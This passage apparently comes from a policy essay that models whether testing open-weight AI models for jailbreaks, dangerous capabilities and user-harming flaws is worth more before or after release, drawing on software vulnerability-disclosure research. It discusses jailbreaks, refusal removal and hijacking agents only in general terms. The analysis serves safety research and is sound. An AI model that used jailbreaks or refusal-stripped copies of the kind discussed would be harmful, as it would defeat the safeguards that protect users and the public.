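With the other numbers fixed and K and P at zero, testing is worth 0.21 × e × H before release and 0.32 × s × H after release. Testing before release is therefore worth more whenever e is more than about one and a half times s. The result depends mostly on how much of the harm a fix can remove while the developer still has the only copy, compared with how much comes from people who would accept a fix later.

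The result for dangerous capabilities is hard to overturn. Even if testers always found the capability after release and everyone willing to update their copy did so immediately, repairs would prevent only 5% of the harm. Early testing would do worse than the 0.016H in the table only if the developer ignored more than nine in ten early findings.

Later testing is also worth more for flaws that harm users, and this result is fairly robust. It would hold even if the developer acted on every early finding, and would reverse only if uptake dropped below about 29%. The second formula has no separate term for whether the developer produces a fix, so u has to include that too. If the developer acts on only 70% of late findings, the value of later testing falls to about 0.20H, which is still more than the 0.168H for early testing.

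For jailbreaks, the difference between testing before and after release is too small to show which is worth more. Raising s from 5% to 7% reverses the ranking, as does any K − P above about 0.006H. Neither kind of testing prevents much harm through repairs, so a jailbreak report is useful mainly for what other people can do with it.

The share s may be much higher for a very large model that most people can use only through a hosting company. In that case e should be higher too, because a model trained to refuse will also refuse the host's customers. If s and e were both 0.5, early testing would be worth 0.105H and later testing 0.16H.

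Researchers have measured few of these inputs. They know most about e, from laboratory tests of how well data filtering and refusal training withstand tampering, but most of these tests measure what a model can still do rather than the harm it causes. Nobody seems to have measured s, one of the two numbers that matter most. Counts of models with their refusals removed, and of their downloads, don't show how much harm those copies cause.

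The evidence for the other inputs is indirect. Studies of software packages give a rough idea of uptake, and the known cases of developers acting or failing to act are too few to estimate a. To estimate d1 and d2, a developer could publish a dated list of the flaws testers found in the same model before and after release, though the list would miss flaws nobody had found.

### If attackers can find another flaw

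Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether hunting for bugs in ordinary software does any good. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw and reports it. When the maker publishes a patch, attackers learn about the flaw and break into machines whose owners are slow to install the patch. If the researcher says nothing, the flaw does no harm unless an attacker finds it independently.

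Reporting then reduces harm only if p × (C1 + C2) > C2. Here p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C1 is the damage attackers do while only they know about it, and C2 is the damage after it becomes public. If C1 is a quarter of C2, for example, the chance of rediscovery must be above 80%.

Rescorla thought it was usually far lower. He examined 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database and found little sign that discoveries slowed as programs aged. On the most favourable reading, half of a program's vulnerabilities would still be undiscovered after roughly two and a half years or three and a half years; he gives both figures. If a program has many undiscovered flaws, removing one leaves an attacker with almost as many to choose from.

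Other security specialists disagreed. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange, Thor Lancelot Simon said that in his experience different people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla replied that the question needed more study. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found that vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD do run out. He later added a note that, in a larger data set, this depletion started later and was slower than he had predicted.

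Rescorla's argument fits jailbreaks well. People keep finding new ones, so an attacker who loses one can often use another. This makes fixing a single jailbreak less valuable both before and after release, and is another reason to give e a low value. The argument fits dangerous capabilities less well, because a model that never learned a subject has few other ways to reveal it. Attackers may find the same capability in another model, but that is a question of marginal risk.

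Rescorla argues against bug hunting but also gives a reason to do it early. He notes that the case against it is weaker if a company can fix a flaw without revealing it. This is difficult for released software, because attackers may be able to work out the flaw by studying the patch. A developer that has not yet published a model doesn't have this problem, since attackers have no flawed copy to exploit.

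After release, slow patching makes disclosure more harmful, but the harm also depends on what the tester publishes. Rescorla cites a study by Browne and colleagues in which break-ins stayed fairly rare while attackers had only a description of a flaw, then rose sharply once they had tools to exploit it. If the same is true of AI models, a tester can keep P low by describing a flaw without publishing working prompts.

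Attackers may also be more likely to rediscover a flaw in an open-weight model than in the software Rescorla studied, because they can test downloaded weights unobserved. If so, keeping the flaw secret protects people for less time, and a public warning does less additional damage.

Rescorla limited his criticism to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and thought research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. In the same exchange, Ariel Waissbein told him that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and finds general solutions. Both points are about K, because reporting another variation on a known jailbreak adds almost nothing to it, while finding a weakness nobody had thought to test for could improve many later models.

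### When a fix is hard to spread

In 2019, OpenAI delayed publishing the full weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics replied with arguments from software security, such as the argument that defenders need access to a threat to prepare for it. Shevlane and Dafoe examined when those arguments hold. They argue that publishing helps defenders only if an effective solution exists and defenders can spread it at a reasonable cost.

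Software often meets both conditions, since makers can write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Locks do not, so when a researcher in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locking system in every building that used a master key.

A flaw in an open-weight model is somewhere between the two, because a corrected checkpoint is easy to publish but helps only where people who have the model choose to install it. If the flaw is a jailbreak or a dangerous capability, the person who would have to install the fix may be the one who wants to exploit the flaw.

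This supports giving s and u so much weight in the formula for later testing. Some harms also can't be fixed by changing the model. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which society can't easily change.

Shevlane and Dafoe also show why P should vary by case. Publishing helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to use a finding but could not have made it themselves. For a jailbreak report, these attackers are mainly people who can reach the model only through a hosting service and can't write jailbreaks themselves. In the invented example, testing after release is no longer worth more for flaws that harm users if P is more than 0.15H, which could happen if a tester publishes a ready-made way to hijack other people's agents.

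They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered research and trained models in general, not flaw reports, and left out benefits unrelated to security. A short warning that helps companies choose a safer model could do much more good than harm, even if publishing the model itself did not.

For unintended harms, they suggest that researchers can sometimes delay publication until they have fixed the technology. So developers have good reason to test early for flaws that harm users, even though later testing is worth more for those flaws in the example.

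### Whether one release can inform the next

A developer can have a model tested both before and after release. In the example, a flaw that harms users has a 79% chance of remaining unfixed after early testing. If testers test again after release, the two rounds together prevent about 0.40H, compared with 0.29H for later testing alone.

Findings from testing one model can also help with the next. Thinking Machines wants developers to let each release inform the following one, and this could make K large enough to change the ranking even for dangerous capabilities. Suppose testers discover a dangerous capability after release, so the developer knows to look for it in its next model. If this raises the chance of finding it early in that model from 30% to 90%, it prevents an additional 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 of the harm that the capability would do there. If that harm is as large as H, the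 gain is well above the 0.19H that later testing needs. If the next model has only an even chance of having the same capability, the gain is 0.168H, which is slightly too small.

A published finding can also help several developers at once, so K may add up across many models. This may be the best argument the signatories of the industry letter have, because it doesn't depend on anyone fixing the copies already in circulation.

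But the gain reaches later models only if their developers test before release and act on what they find. DeepSeek seems to have ignored an old finding, since a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The people who benefit also aren't always the ones who bore the risk, and a better second model doesn't compensate someone whom an attacker harmed with the first.

The harm added by the second model may also be smaller than H. If the first model remains available with the same dangerous capability, removing that capability from the second prevents harm only to the extent that the second would have been more capable or easier to use.

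K also doesn't depend entirely on a public release. Vetted researchers with the early access that Thinking Machines proposes could find some of the same weaknesses while the developer still held every copy. Only the additional weaknesses that a larger and more varied group finds should count in favour of testing after release. There may be many of these in unusual languages, professions or products. There are probably fewer for biological weapons, because few people can run a serious test and a developer could invite many of them in advance.
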